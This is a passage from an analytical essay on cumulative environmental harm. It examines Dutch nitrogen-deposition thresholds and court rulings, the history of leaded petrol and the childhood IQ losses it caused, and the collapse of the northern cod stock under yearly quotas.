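- Some of the measures to cut emissions were not yet in force, and nobody could show with enough certainty how much each hectare would gain from them.
- Officials could allot the room before the deposition had actually fallen.
- The state already owed the reserves some of these measures under other parts of the directive, so it could not also use them to cancel out the effects of new projects.

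Since the reductions were uncertain, they had created no room to allot, so neither the permits nor the exemptions had a basis. An authority may exempt small deposits only if it has first properly assessed their total. The Dutch had assessed the total and reserved room for the small projects, but that room came from the same uncertain reductions. The judges found that nobody had validly shown the total of the exempt deposits to be safe, not that 1 mol was too much for a bog.

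The government had argued that it would monitor the results every year and make adjustments, which is more or less what the survivability criterion requires. The judges didn't accept this as a substitute for certainty in advance. Their apparent strictness makes sense because a province can't easily take back a permit once the farmer has built the stable, and the nitrogen stays in the soil. In discussing grazing and manure, Kokott also doubted whether officials would closely monitor an activity they had initially assumed was insignificant.

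### The cost of stopping at once

The authorities had expected the ruling. They had already suspended approvals under the programme from 23 May, according to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of parliament. Farmers now also needed permits for grazing and spreading manure. The agriculture minister told parliament in a letter of 11 June (Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit, *Voortgang Natura 2000*, 2019) that the ruling had immediate and serious consequences for individual businesses. It also affected government plans for flood protection, infrastructure, housing and the climate.

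About 18,000 building and infrastructure projects stalled, according to press reports. In 2020 the government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 km/h, partly to free up nitrogen emissions for construction. Parliament then exempted the construction phase of projects from nitrogen permits, but the Council's judges rejected that exemption too in November 2022. People who had only needed to report their projects under the programme found that they had no valid permission for what they had built. In March 2025 the Council was still advising on a bill to legalise such projects.

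The burden fell somewhat arbitrarily. One of the six farms was a dairy farm that would have added at most 0.18 mol to one reserve and 0.06 mol to another. Decades of emissions from other people's cattle, cars and chimneys had caused the overload, but the owner applied when there was no room left for more nitrogen. If the authorities had enforced the critical loads from the start, they would have had to reject or clean up many more projects, but over a longer time.

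Federal law in the United States has recently moved away from requiring agencies to consider cumulative effects. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but they may approve it even if the effects are bad. From 1978, apart from a break between 2020 and 2022, federal regulations required these studies to cover cumulative effects, including those of minor actions that become significant together. In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality moved to withdraw the regulations. In May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned a planned 88-mile railway in Utah for carrying crude oil. It held that the agency in charge did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects.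 American agencies may still consider the wider total, but unlike Dutch provinces, they do not have to.

### Deposits too small to measure

After 2019, Dutch officials had to assess projects one at a time, without the programme's bookkeeping. They kept using AERIUS, which treated a deposit as zero only if it was below 0.005 mol per hectare a year. That is one hundred-thousandth of the bog's critical load, and people were bound to question whether anyone could really know a deposit that precisely.

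In *Expertoordeel rekenkundige ondergrens bij project-specifieke berekeningen van stikstofdeposities* (2025), an opinion for the agriculture ministry, Arthur Petersen answered that nobody could. Petersen is an expert on scientific method with a background in atmospheric science. He proposed raising the lower limit two hundredfold, to 1 mol.

Petersen reviewed estimates of the smallest deposit that instruments can detect. They ranged from 6 to 35 mol, so he took 10 mol as the order of magnitude. Nobody can check a model's result for a single source far below that level. Because instruments may improve, he set his limit ten times lower, at 1 mol, which he expects to hold for many years. He argued that a calculated deposit below 1 mol is too hard to tell apart from zero for anyone to attribute it to a particular farm, and that officials should therefore round it down to zero, since a more exact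 figure would give false certainty (*schijnzekerheid*).

He pointed out that Germany and Ireland use 21 mol, and that his figure of 1 mol matches the old programme's limit by coincidence. The programme's limit was a policy choice about which projects to exempt, while he meant his to mark where the model stops being reliable.

| Limit for one source, in mol per hectare a year | Where it comes from | Share of the bog's critical load | Sources needed to reach 500 mol |
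|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | AERIUS in 2025 | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | Lower limit in the 2015 programme | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 | Upper limit in the 2015 programme, and Petersen's proposal | 0.2% | 500 |
| 15 | The German court's 3%, applied to this bog | 3% | 34 |
| 21 | German and Irish limits for calculations | 4.2% | 24 |

Petersen's opponents concede much of this. In 2020 a government committee under Leen Hordijk found AERIUS unfit for judging individual permits and used the same phrase about false certainty. But the committee wanted to keep the 0.005 mol limit for the time being, because without it many small extra emissions could add up to a large rise in deposition.

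Petersen replied that this reasoning has no scientific basis when officials judge a single project, because they cannot attribute any effect to it. The national figures would still include the deposits. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had observed that they become part of the background, which the government measures and models separately. The state would also still have to protect the reserves from the total nitrogen deposited.

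The minister then asked the Council of State for advice on introducing the limit. In May 2025 its advisory division called the proposal "vulnerable" (Raad van State, 2025). The division wrote that a deposit nobody can measure still exists, and that a model can estimate it from the size of the source, the distance, the weather and the terrain. It relied on work by RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, which found that deposition at a given spot rises in proportion to emissions, so even a small source leaves some deposit. If officials ignore small deposits, they will therefore always underestimate the total.

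One precedent favoured Petersen. In 2023 the Council's judges had allowed officials to ignore deposits more than 25 km from their source, because this cut-off reflected the best scientific knowledge. The advisory division doubted that the judges would accept the 1 mol limit on the same grounds. The experts who had reviewed Petersen's opinion did not agree on every part of it, and a 2024 study by TNO and the University of Amsterdam had found no basis in atmospheric science for any specific limit. The division also warned that judges might treat the new limit as, in effect, a policy threshold. In that case, the government would need to have assessed the total of all exempt deposits in advance, as in 2019.

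Officials may be able to estimate roughly what 500 farms deposit, even though Petersen is probably right that they can't know whether a given farm deposits 0.3 mol or 0.6. If the model gives just under 1 mol for each farm and is typically wrong by 1 mol, in either direction and independently, the total is about 500 mol, give or take 22. If the errors instead have a common cause and every figure is three times too high, the true total is still about 167 mol, a third of what the bog can take. Rounding each deposit to zero gives a total of zero, which everybody in the dispute knows is wrong.

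### Parfit's torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with one victim each. Every torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, but is in severe pain by the end. Then the torturers reorganise so that each turns the switch only once on each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but now no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse.

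Parfit thought it absurd that the new arrangement could excuse the torturers. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone. The torturers also know what the others are doing, so none can plead ignorance of the total harm.

A limit of 1 mol would similarly allow a large deposit to be split among many small sources. A factory that deposited 400 mol on a bog would need a permit, but 450 stables that each deposited 0.9 mol would not, even though their total would be 405 mol. The stable owners also could not claim they had no way of knowing about the overload, because the government publishes which reserves are overloaded.

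Some philosophers doubt that harms like those in Parfit's example are possible. Shelly Kagan argued in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) that if a victim starts out feeling fine and ends up feeling terrible, some turn of the switch must change what the victim would report. Each torturer then runs a small risk of causing a noticeable harm, and that risk is reason enough to stop. This dispute hardly matters for the bog, because officials have a reason to count each deposit whether it is part of a joint harm or carries a small chance of tipping the balance between moss and grass.

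But this argument for counting a deposit doesn't show that it should be forbidden. Parfit's torturers produce nothing of value, while farmers produce milk and builders produce houses. One more mole also does no harm that anyone needs to prevent on a bog that receives only 100 mol a year, so Parfit's argument works against the farm only where enough others are adding nitrogen too.

That condition makes Petersen's limit riskier than the old threshold of the same size. Under the 2015 programme, officials set aside room for small deposits and cut the limit to 0.05 mol when that room was nearly used up. The room turned out not to exist, but someone was supposed to keep count of the deposits. Under a fixed calculation limit, a 1 mol deposit would count as zero whether it was the bog's first or its five-hundredth, and no permit decision would take it into account. The rise would appear in the background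 figures only after the stables had been built.

The advisory division of the Raad van State thought that a lower limit would be defensible only after the government had carried out a robust package of measures to restore the reserves. A court in The Hague had already ordered part of that work in January 2025, requiring the state to bring half the area of nitrogen-sensitive nature below its critical load by the end of 2030, with priority for the most vulnerable habitats. That half could then have room for small new deposits, but each exempt deposit would still add to the overload wherever it remained.

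## Leaded petrol: a loss too small to see in any one person

The lead in petrol did much of its harm to children's intelligence. The average loss was about as large as the error in a single intelligence test, so a test could not reliably show it in any one child. For some fifty years, American health officials judged the fuel mainly by whether people had lead poisoning, which doctors could detect in hardly anyone who had only breathed exhaust fumes.

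### How lead got into petrol

In 1921, engineers at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which let the company build more powerful cars. The fuel went on sale in February 1923 under the name Ethyl. Needleman (1998) notes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the word "lead" did not appear on the label.

Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe how a chemist wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, to warn that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but another objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the manufacturers, they replied that they had no experimental data but expected the lead in an average street to be too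 little to detect.

In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died and 35 others became severely ill. New York City and several states banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. Everybody there wanted safer factories but disagreed about the exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead, said people might control conditions in a factory, but asked how they would control the whole country.

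Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who worked for the manufacturers, promised that they would stop selling the fuel "from that moment" if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public.

### Who had to prove what

The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent seven months studying 252 men. There were 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, 57 men who did the same jobs without it, and 61 who worked in factories with a lot of lead dust. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel. It also warned that longer experience might reveal chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and it urged Congress to pay for further investigation.

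This arrangement came close to meeting the survivability criterion, since the companies could sell the fuel while someone independent was supposed to watch for harm. But the independent monitoring never happened. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the Public Health Service refused to fund more studies and took Kehoe's advice to leave them to the industry. For about forty years, most American research on lead came from a Cincinnati laboratory that the industry paid for and Kehoe directed.

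Henderson had wanted the manufacturers to prove the fuel harmless before they sold it. An industry spokesman correctly objected in 1975 that nobody can be certain a substance has no ill effects. Kehoe's rule was flawed in a different way because, as the historian Alan Loeb pointed out, it suited the Ethyl company whether or not the fuel was harmful. The company could go on selling the fuel if it was harmless, and could still sell a harmful fuel for the decades it would take to prove the harm, while the public carried the risk.

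In 1959 the Public Health Service raised the amount of lead it would accept in each gallon of petrol, and no one limited the total. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* gives American consumption in 1970 as 89 billion gallons, with about 2.2 grams of lead in each. That comes to almost a kilogram of lead for every person in the country.

### A threshold for each person

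Kehoe (1960), in *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, put the threshold for lead poisoning at about 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, or roughly 80 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), the unit doctors use today. He had measured blood lead in groups of factory workers and classed a group's exposure as safe if it had no cases of poisoning. In 1966 he told a Senate hearing that small children did not develop poisoning below the same level.

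Kehoe was more careful in his lectures than he appears in the accounts by Needleman and Nriagu, who both side against him. He said that the combined lead from food, water and air had to stay within limits, and that research might yet identify toxic effects that nobody could then recognise. But he also said that lead was harmless below the threshold.

Clair Patterson, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology, broke this consensus. He was measuring traces of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the surrounding air and equipment kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory and began to measure how much lead people had added to the environment in modern times. He and his colleagues found that recent snow in Greenland contained about 500 times the natural concentration of lead.

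Kehoe found lead in everybody he tested and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. His first comparison group worked in the same factory as the men who handled tetraethyl lead. When critics objected, he tested people in a Mexican village, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes. Patterson argued that Kehoe's "normal" levels were only typical, because the comparison groups were contaminated too. He estimated in *Lead Pollution* that blood naturally contained less than 1 µg/dL of lead, while the average American had 25. Kehoe could regard 25 as comfortably below 80, but by Patterson's estimate it was at least 25 times the natural amount.

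Kehoe also relied on experiments in which volunteers eventually excreted as much lead as they took in. He inferred that the body could cope. But the balance showed only that the amount of lead in their bodies had stopped rising, which can happen at a harmful level. Patterson added that Kehoe had left out the lead the volunteers breathed in.

Another weakness of the threshold was that it depended on doctors' diagnoses. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes Henderson's 1925 warning that 999 out of a thousand ordinary physicians would probably miss poisoning from inhaled lead. If doctors recognise only severe cases, and severe cases occur only at high blood lead levels, then low levels will look safe. Doctors may then use a low level to rule out lead as the cause of milder symptoms. Kehoe warned against this circular reasoning in his lectures, but added that good research often needed such a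 procedure.

Patterson thought that harm increased continuously with exposure. In 1965 he had little direct evidence of this in people and inferred it mostly from how far lead had risen above its natural level, so Kehoe had some reason to call him an outsider to medicine. But Patterson described the risk correctly. *Lead*, a Caltech article published that October, reports his warning that people might recognise only many decades later that large parts of the population had suffered needlessly.

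The American Petroleum Institute stopped funding Patterson's research, and the Public Health Service didn't renew its contract with him. When the National Academy of Sciences assembled a panel on airborne lead in 1970, it left him out and asked industry scientists to write some of the report.

### What children's teeth showed

Teeth are a better record of childhood exposure than blood, which holds lead for only a month or so. In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured the lead in children's teeth and compared 58 children who had a lot of it with 100 who had little. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. Those with more lead scored worse on an intelligence test and on measures of attention and speech processing, and none of the 39 other variables they examined could explain the differences.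 Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children, who were included whatever their lead level, and reported more problems as the lead in their teeth increased.

Other scientists accused Needleman of manipulating his results to exaggerate the risk, and questioned how he had chosen the children and analysed the data. The federal Office of Research Integrity investigated for three years. Education Week's *Health Column* (1994) reports that the office found errors in his published accounts but no scientific misconduct. According to an obituary in the Valley News, the investigators did not find that any mistakes had influenced his conclusions.

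In 1994 Stuart Pocock and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that linked lead to lower intelligence in children. According to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*, they concluded that low exposure might cause a small loss of intelligence, but that the statistics did not rule out other explanations.

American health authorities meanwhile kept lowering the blood level at which they thought a child needed attention. The last column shows how old someone born in 1968 was at each change.

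| Year | Level of concern for children, in µg/dL | Age of a person born in 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 40 | 2 |
| 1975 | 30 | 7 |
| 1985 | 25 | 17 |
| 1991 | 10 | 23 |
| 2012 | 5 | 44 |
| 2021 | 3.5 | 53 |

In 1970, a two-year-old with a blood lead level of 20 µg/dL was well within the official limit. The authorities did not class that level as a concern until 1991, when the child was an adult. The two most recent figures mark the most exposed 2.5% of young children. They are not safety thresholds, and health agencies now say that they know of no safe level.

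### Adding up the lost points

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, tried to add up the damage to everyone alive in the United States in 2015. They began with national surveys that measured blood lead in 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. They had no such surveys for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from sales of leaded petrol. They based these estimates on curves fitted to the years 1976 to 1993, when children's blood lead fell closely in step with those sales.

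They then assigned an IQ loss to each range of blood lead levels and multiplied it by the number of people from each birth year who were still alive. The total loss was 824 million points, an average of 2.6 for each of 318 million people. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points, and 78% of them had blood lead levels above 15 µg/dL as small children.

These estimates are uncertain. No survey measured blood lead in the worst-affected group when they were toddlers, so their exposure is inferred entirely from the petrol curves. The method assumes that a gallon of leaded petrol had the same effect on blood lead in 1968 as in 1980. Children also took in lead from paint and pipes, so petrol can't account for all 824 million points. On the other hand, a single blood test misses years of earlier exposure, which probably makes the estimated loss too low.

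The biggest dispute is over how much IQ a child loses at each blood lead level. McFarland and colleagues used a 2005 analysis by Bruce Lanphear and others, which pooled seven studies that followed children over time. In that analysis, children lost about four points as their blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, about two more by 20, and about one more by 30. More than half of the loss therefore comes from the lowest part of the range, where other influences on IQ can most easily mask an effect of lead or be mistaken for one.

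Claire Ernhart had run one of the seven studies and had been one of Needleman's accusers. In *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006), she objected that the researchers had chosen to measure lead at around the time of the IQ test because that measure gave the strongest association. She suspected that the association partly reflected differences between families. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that the team had agreed in advance, with Ernhart's support, to choose the measure this way, and that several other studies had also found recent or lifetime lead to be the best predictor.

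Ernhart had a point, because choosing the strongest predictor in advance is still a way of choosing the strongest result. But some economists now compare children whose exposure differed because of a regulation or an accident, which makes differences between families less of a problem. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, cite five such studies of cognition that can be compared directly with ordinary statistical adjustment. The estimated harm from lead was larger in these studies than with ordinary adjustment, perhaps because blood tests measure exposure so roughly. It seems safe to say that the children of the 1960s and 1970s lost some cognitive ability, but the average loss could well differ by a point or two from McFarland's figure.

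### What 2.6 points does to a population

An IQ test can easily be wrong by three points, and nobody knows what a person would have scored without lead, so no doctor could find a loss of 2.6 points in a patient. The loss would also be hard to detect in a small study. If the committee of 1926 had given IQ tests to its 134 exposed men and 57 comparable unexposed men, chance alone would typically have produced a difference of about 2.4 points between the groups.

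The loss is easier to see at the extremes of a large population. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, which is two standard deviations below the mean. If the mean falls to 97.4, 70 is only 1.83 standard deviations below it (27.4 ÷ 15), and 3.4% of people score lower.

| Average loss, in IQ points | Share below 70 | Share above 130 |
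|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.3 (if McFarland's average is twice too high) | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.6 (everyone alive in 2015) | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 5.9 (people born 1966–1970) | 5.4% | 0.8% |

In a country of 318 million, the rise from 2.3% to 3.4% adds about 3.5 million people with scores below 70, roughly the range in which psychologists diagnose intellectual disability. A threshold applied to each person hides this, because every one of them might have had a blood lead level their doctor considered normal.

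The table assumes everyone lost the same amount, but losses varied. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five had an average blood lead level of 20.8 µg/dL, compared with 14.9 µg/dL for white children.

The same three researchers used their exposure estimates again in 2024 to study mental health. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* reports that lead reduced the well-being of 151 million Americans, through anxiety and depression as well as milder distress. Aaron Reuben compared the effect on most people to a "low-grade fever", which makes life slightly harder but doesn't send anyone to hospital. This finding doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, since any mistake in the petrol curves would affect both.

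### Why rising scores hid the loss

Schools and armies might have noticed that millions of children were losing IQ points if scores had not been rising overall. The political scientist James Flynn found that Americans gained about three points a decade between 1932 and 1978, probably because of better schooling, nutrition and health, among other causes. If scores would have risen by 15 points over several decades without lead, and lead took away six, people would have seen a gain of nine points and had no reason to look for a loss.

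Test publishers also reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, so a child's score shows only how that child compares with others of the same generation. Almost all American children born between 1966 and 1980 had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, so there were hardly any American children of the same age with less lead to compare them with. Kehoe had run into the same problem in his factory.

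### What the phase-out could not repair

The United States began to remove lead from petrol partly because lead ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet new limits on other exhaust gases. Petrol stations had to start selling unleaded fuel in 1974, and most new cars needed it from 1975. Concern about health then led to further cuts, and by 1987 leaded petrol contained less than 0.1 grams of lead a gallon. The average blood lead level of American children fell from 15 µg/dL in 1978 to 3.6 µg/dL two decades later. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

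The level of lead in the blood falls quickly when exposure stops, but by then some of the lead has moved into the bones. It can return to the blood during pregnancy or when bones thin in old age. City soil also holds lead, which wind and traffic stir back into the air. Chen and colleagues report that 30% to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles still comes from petrol burned in the past.

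No known treatment restores the lost IQ. McFarland and colleagues expect the total loss to fall from 824 million points in 2015 to 709 million in 2030, but only because people who lost IQ points will die. In the stock-and-repair model, an injured cohort's recovery rate is close to zero, and the population average improves as less damaged children replace that cohort.

Large amounts of lead are still being released in poorer countries, much of it from unsafe battery recycling. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.9 million deaths worldwide from lead in 2019, and the World Health Organization puts the figure for 2021 above 1.5 million. An increase that large in two years probably owes more to new methods than to new exposure. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the IQ losses of today's children cost the world $3.4 trillion a year, or between $0.8 trillion and $4.9 trillion depending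 on the assumptions. In North America, the loss in lifetime earnings could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.5%, because children's lead levels there are now so low that the estimate depends on the disputed part of the curve.

### Did anyone survive it?

The American population survived leaded petrol, and so did the country's economy and schools. An official who considered only these would have to call the 1926 decision survivable.

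Recovery capacity is harder to judge. The country eventually noticed and corrected the error, and its regular blood surveys would now reveal a new rise in lead. But for forty years the industry controlled most of the research, and the challenge came from a scientist who was trying to measure the age of the Earth. The first big cut in lead came from the need to protect catalytic converters. If either had come twenty years later, another generation would have grown up with the same exposure. Because the correction owed so much to luck, it is hard to credit the 1926 decision with it.

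Leaded petrol narrowly passes the survivability criterion for the country as a whole, but it fails for individuals. Most of the people born between 1966 and 1970 are alive and many have done well, but the brain damage happened before they could read, and the correction helped their children instead of them. A judge who applies the criterion separately to each birth cohort will find that leaded petrol fails, and would have had to stop the fuel's use while its harm was still only suspected.

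## Northern cod: cautious yearly quotas and a collapsed stock

Canada limited the total catch of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, and after 1977 it aimed to leave about four-fifths of the fish in the sea each year. The stock still collapsed. Officials calculated each quota from an estimate of how many fish there were, and for much of the 1980s that estimate was far too high.

### The fishery and its quota

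Northern cod live between southern Labrador and the northern Grand Bank, a shallow stretch of ocean off south-eastern Newfoundland. For centuries people caught them mainly from small boats in summer, when the fish came close to shore. In the 1950s and 1960s, foreign trawlers began to catch them offshore as well, even in winter. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), and then declined through the 1970s.

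In 1977 Canada took control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, which kept foreign fleets out of most of the area. The government then aimed to limit each year's catch to about 20% of the fish big enough to catch. Scientists had calculated that a larger share would bring in slightly more fish in the long run, so the target included a safety margin. The stock partly recovered, companies expanded their fleets and processing plants, and by 1988 the quota was 266,000 tonnes (Forward, 2026, *In cod we trust*).

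The yearly quota limited the whole fleet's cumulative catch, and officials could correct each estimate of the stock when they made a new one the next year. Because the quota was set at 20% of the stock, it would fall if the stock shrank.

### Why the catch rates stayed high

Nobody can count cod directly, so government scientists relied on two kinds of evidence. Every autumn a research vessel towed a standard net at positions chosen at random across the whole area. The results varied widely from year to year, since a tow might hit a dense shoal or miss it. The scientists also used the catch rates of commercial trawlers, in tonnes per hour of fishing, which came from far more tows and looked steadier.

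But skippers fish where they expect to find cod, not at random. Suppose the cod form ten equally dense shoals, and a trawler can catch five tonnes an hour in any of them. If six shoals disappear and the crew can find the other four, the trawler still catches five tonnes an hour, although 60% of the fish have gone. Something like this happened around 1990, as the remaining northern cod crowded into fewer places. Crews were also getting better at finding fish, which raised catch rates further. Both effects made the stock look bigger than it was. Because this error was systematic, data from more trawlers would not have averaged it out.

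It is less certain how much reliance on commercial catch rates contributed to the collapse. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) cautioned that not all the lessons people had drawn from northern cod had been checked against the data, and he examined this one. In *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, Walters and Maguire (1996) argued more broadly that optimistic assessments can lead to overfishing by directly raising the current year's quota, and that optimistic long-term forecasts can do so by encouraging an industry to build more boats and plants than the stock can support.

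### One-fifth of the wrong number

If there are a million tonnes of cod but the estimate is two million, a quota of 20% of the estimate is 400,000 tonnes, or 40% of the real stock. How much harm this does depends on whether the estimate falls as the stock declines.

In the table, the fish left after each season increase by a quarter before the next one, so a quota of 20% of the true stock keeps the stock constant. In the third column, the estimate is always twice the true stock. In the last column, high catch rates keep the estimate at two million tonnes, so the quota stays at 400,000 tonnes.

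| Start of year | Stock if the estimate is accurate (thousand tonnes) | Stock if the estimate is always double | Stock if the estimate stays at two million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 563 | 438 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 422 | 47 |

In the last column the fleet takes 40% of the stock in the first year, 53% in the second and 91% in the third, although nobody has raised the quota or broken a rule. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) describes the same pattern in real cod stocks. Fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish, was very high in the years before the collapses and kept rising as the populations shrank.

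### Three years between the warning and the closure

Inshore fishers were the first to notice a problem, as they caught fewer and smaller cod during the 1980s. The federal fisheries department thought that cold coastal water might be keeping the fish offshore. In 1986 three biologists working for an association of inshore fishers concluded that the department had been overestimating the stock, but the department rejected their criticism. The following year a government task group found that the estimates had been too optimistic, but also that the stock had grown since 1977.

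Early in 1989 the department's own scientists revised their estimate sharply. To stay within the usual target, they advised, the quota for that year should be 125,000 tonnes. This was less than half the 1988 quota, which officials had set with the same target in mind. If 125,000 tonnes was about 20% of the stock, then 266,000 tonnes was about 43%. (The two figures are a year apart, so this is only a rough comparison.)

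The government set the 1989 quota at 235,000 tonnes, or about 38% by the same reckoning. Halving it would have closed plants in towns that had little other work. In 1990, an independent panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Newfoundland's Memorial University, confirmed that the fleet was taking too much and recommended an immediate reduction. The government lowered the quota in steps, but the 1992 quota was still 185,000 tonnes, according to The Independent's *DFO ‘rolling the dice’ with cod fishery announcement, says scientist*.

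So by 1989 officials had noticed the error and had the authority to correct it, but they took more than three years to close the fishery. In the last column of the table, the stock doesn't last that long.

### The moratorium

On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government stopped commercial fishing for northern cod. It expected the closure to last two years, but the closure lasted 32, although small inshore fisheries operated in most of those years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) reports that the stock fell by over 90% during the early 1990s.

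About 30,000 people lost their jobs, in what Forward calls the largest layoff in Canadian history. The fish plant in Port Union had employed about 1,000 people, but 200 when it reopened to process shrimp. Many residents moved to Alberta or Toronto. Starting again was hard for those who had only ever fished. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), which blames politics for the collapse, cites a finding by Canada's auditor general that 83% of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school.

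### Overfishing or cold water

The department's scientists at first concluded that an increase in natural mortality (deaths from hunger, cold, disease or predators) had caused the collapse. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, pointed out that the analysis behind this conclusion treated the survey's errors for each age group and year as independent. But a survey can easily miscount every age group at once. If it counts too many fish of all ages one year and the right number the next, the difference will look like a mass death.

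*Why do fish stocks collapse* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, 1997) gives further evidence against a purely natural cause. Some people had blamed the collapse of six Canadian cod populations, including northern cod, on a shortage of young fish. Myers and colleagues found no such shortage in the relevant years, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall reduction of 20%.

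However, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) reports that the collapse coincided with the coldest period in seven decades. Capelin, the small fish that is northern cod's main food, collapsed in 1991. The cod spawning stock kept falling until 1995, three years after the closure, which is hard to explain by legal fishing alone.

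The department's current model estimates that the natural mortality rate was below 0.4 before the collapse and peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. Without fishing, the share of fish that survive a year at rate M is e^(−M), which is about 67% at 0.4 and 8% at 2.5. But the model estimates natural deaths largely from fish that disappear and aren't in the catch records. If crews threw dead fish overboard or landed them without reporting them, fishing caused some of the deaths classed as natural. The department says it can't rule this out.

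The most plausible explanation is that heavy fishing and the cold years together caused the collapse. Fishing had already removed most of the stock's margin when the cold came, and the department's 2026 assessment attributes the collapse to both. Nobody can know whether a stock fished at a true 20% would have survived the cold, but it would have entered those years with many more fish. A quota rule for a wild animal has to allow for some bad years.

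### Why the cod took so long to return

Biologists have several reasons to suspect that a fish population, like the wetland in the earlier example, can have a tipping level:

- Scattered fish may have trouble finding mates or may lose the protection of the group, so each one leaves fewer offspring. Biologists call this an Allee effect, or depensation.
- Predators that eat a roughly constant number of fish take a bigger share of a small population, and may hold it in what they call a predator pit.
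- Fishing may favour cod that mature early and stay small. If the change is genetic, it may take many generations to reverse.

Paul Regular, a scientist at the department, weighed these possibilities in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (2025). He found no sign of an Allee effect, even at the lowest numbers on record. Seals eat young cod but don't appear to be stopping the adult stock from growing. Northern cod now mature differently, but a study of their genome found little genetic change over decades of fishing, so the difference is probably reversible.

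Regular thinks the main obstacle is a lack of food. In 2024 there was still only about a tenth as much capelin as before the collapse. Natural mortality has averaged 0.47 since 1995, which means about 37% of the larger cod die of natural causes each year. Fishing has killed less than 5% a year since 2004. Between 2017 and 2024 the stock's growth and breeding barely made up for the deaths.

In the stock-and-repair model, the recovery rate had fallen because of a change in another species. A judge who looked only for a tipping level in the cod's own breeding would have found none and might have expected the two-year closure to work. Regular's result is weaker than it sounds, because he suspects the stock never got low enough to reveal an Allee effect. Two studies cited by the department did find evidence of one in the neighbouring cod stock off Newfoundland's south coast.

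The industry also changed. Forward reports that the province sold $708 million worth of snow crab in 2025, against $62 million of northern cod. Alberto Wareham, whose company Icewater Seafoods kept processing cod throughout the closure, told a House of Commons committee that most communities had moved on to other species, industries or provinces.

### A limit that moved

The biologist Daniel Pauly gave this sort of history a name in a short essay of 1995, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". Each generation of fisheries scientists, he argued, takes the stock as it was at the start of their careers as normal and measures later losses against that. The next generation starts from a smaller stock and does the same. A shifting baseline is a reference point that moves with the damage, so each comparison shows little change. (A company can run into the same problem if it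 compares each AI model only with the last one.)

From 2010 the department used the average spawning stock of the 1980s as its baseline for northern cod. This was a modest standard, because foreign fleets had depleted the stock before the 1980s. The department considered the stock to be in the "critical zone", where serious harm is occurring, when it was below that level.

In 2023 the department's scientists extended their model back from 1983 to 1954, which should guard well against a shifting baseline. They also changed the limit to 40% of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch, calculated from average conditions over the whole period. The old method had put the 2021 stock at 0.52 times the limit, and the new method put it at 1.16 times. The department acknowledged that the improvement came from lowering the limit, since the new estimate of the stock was slightly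 smaller.

Dividing each stock estimate by its published ratio gives the limit that the scientists were using.

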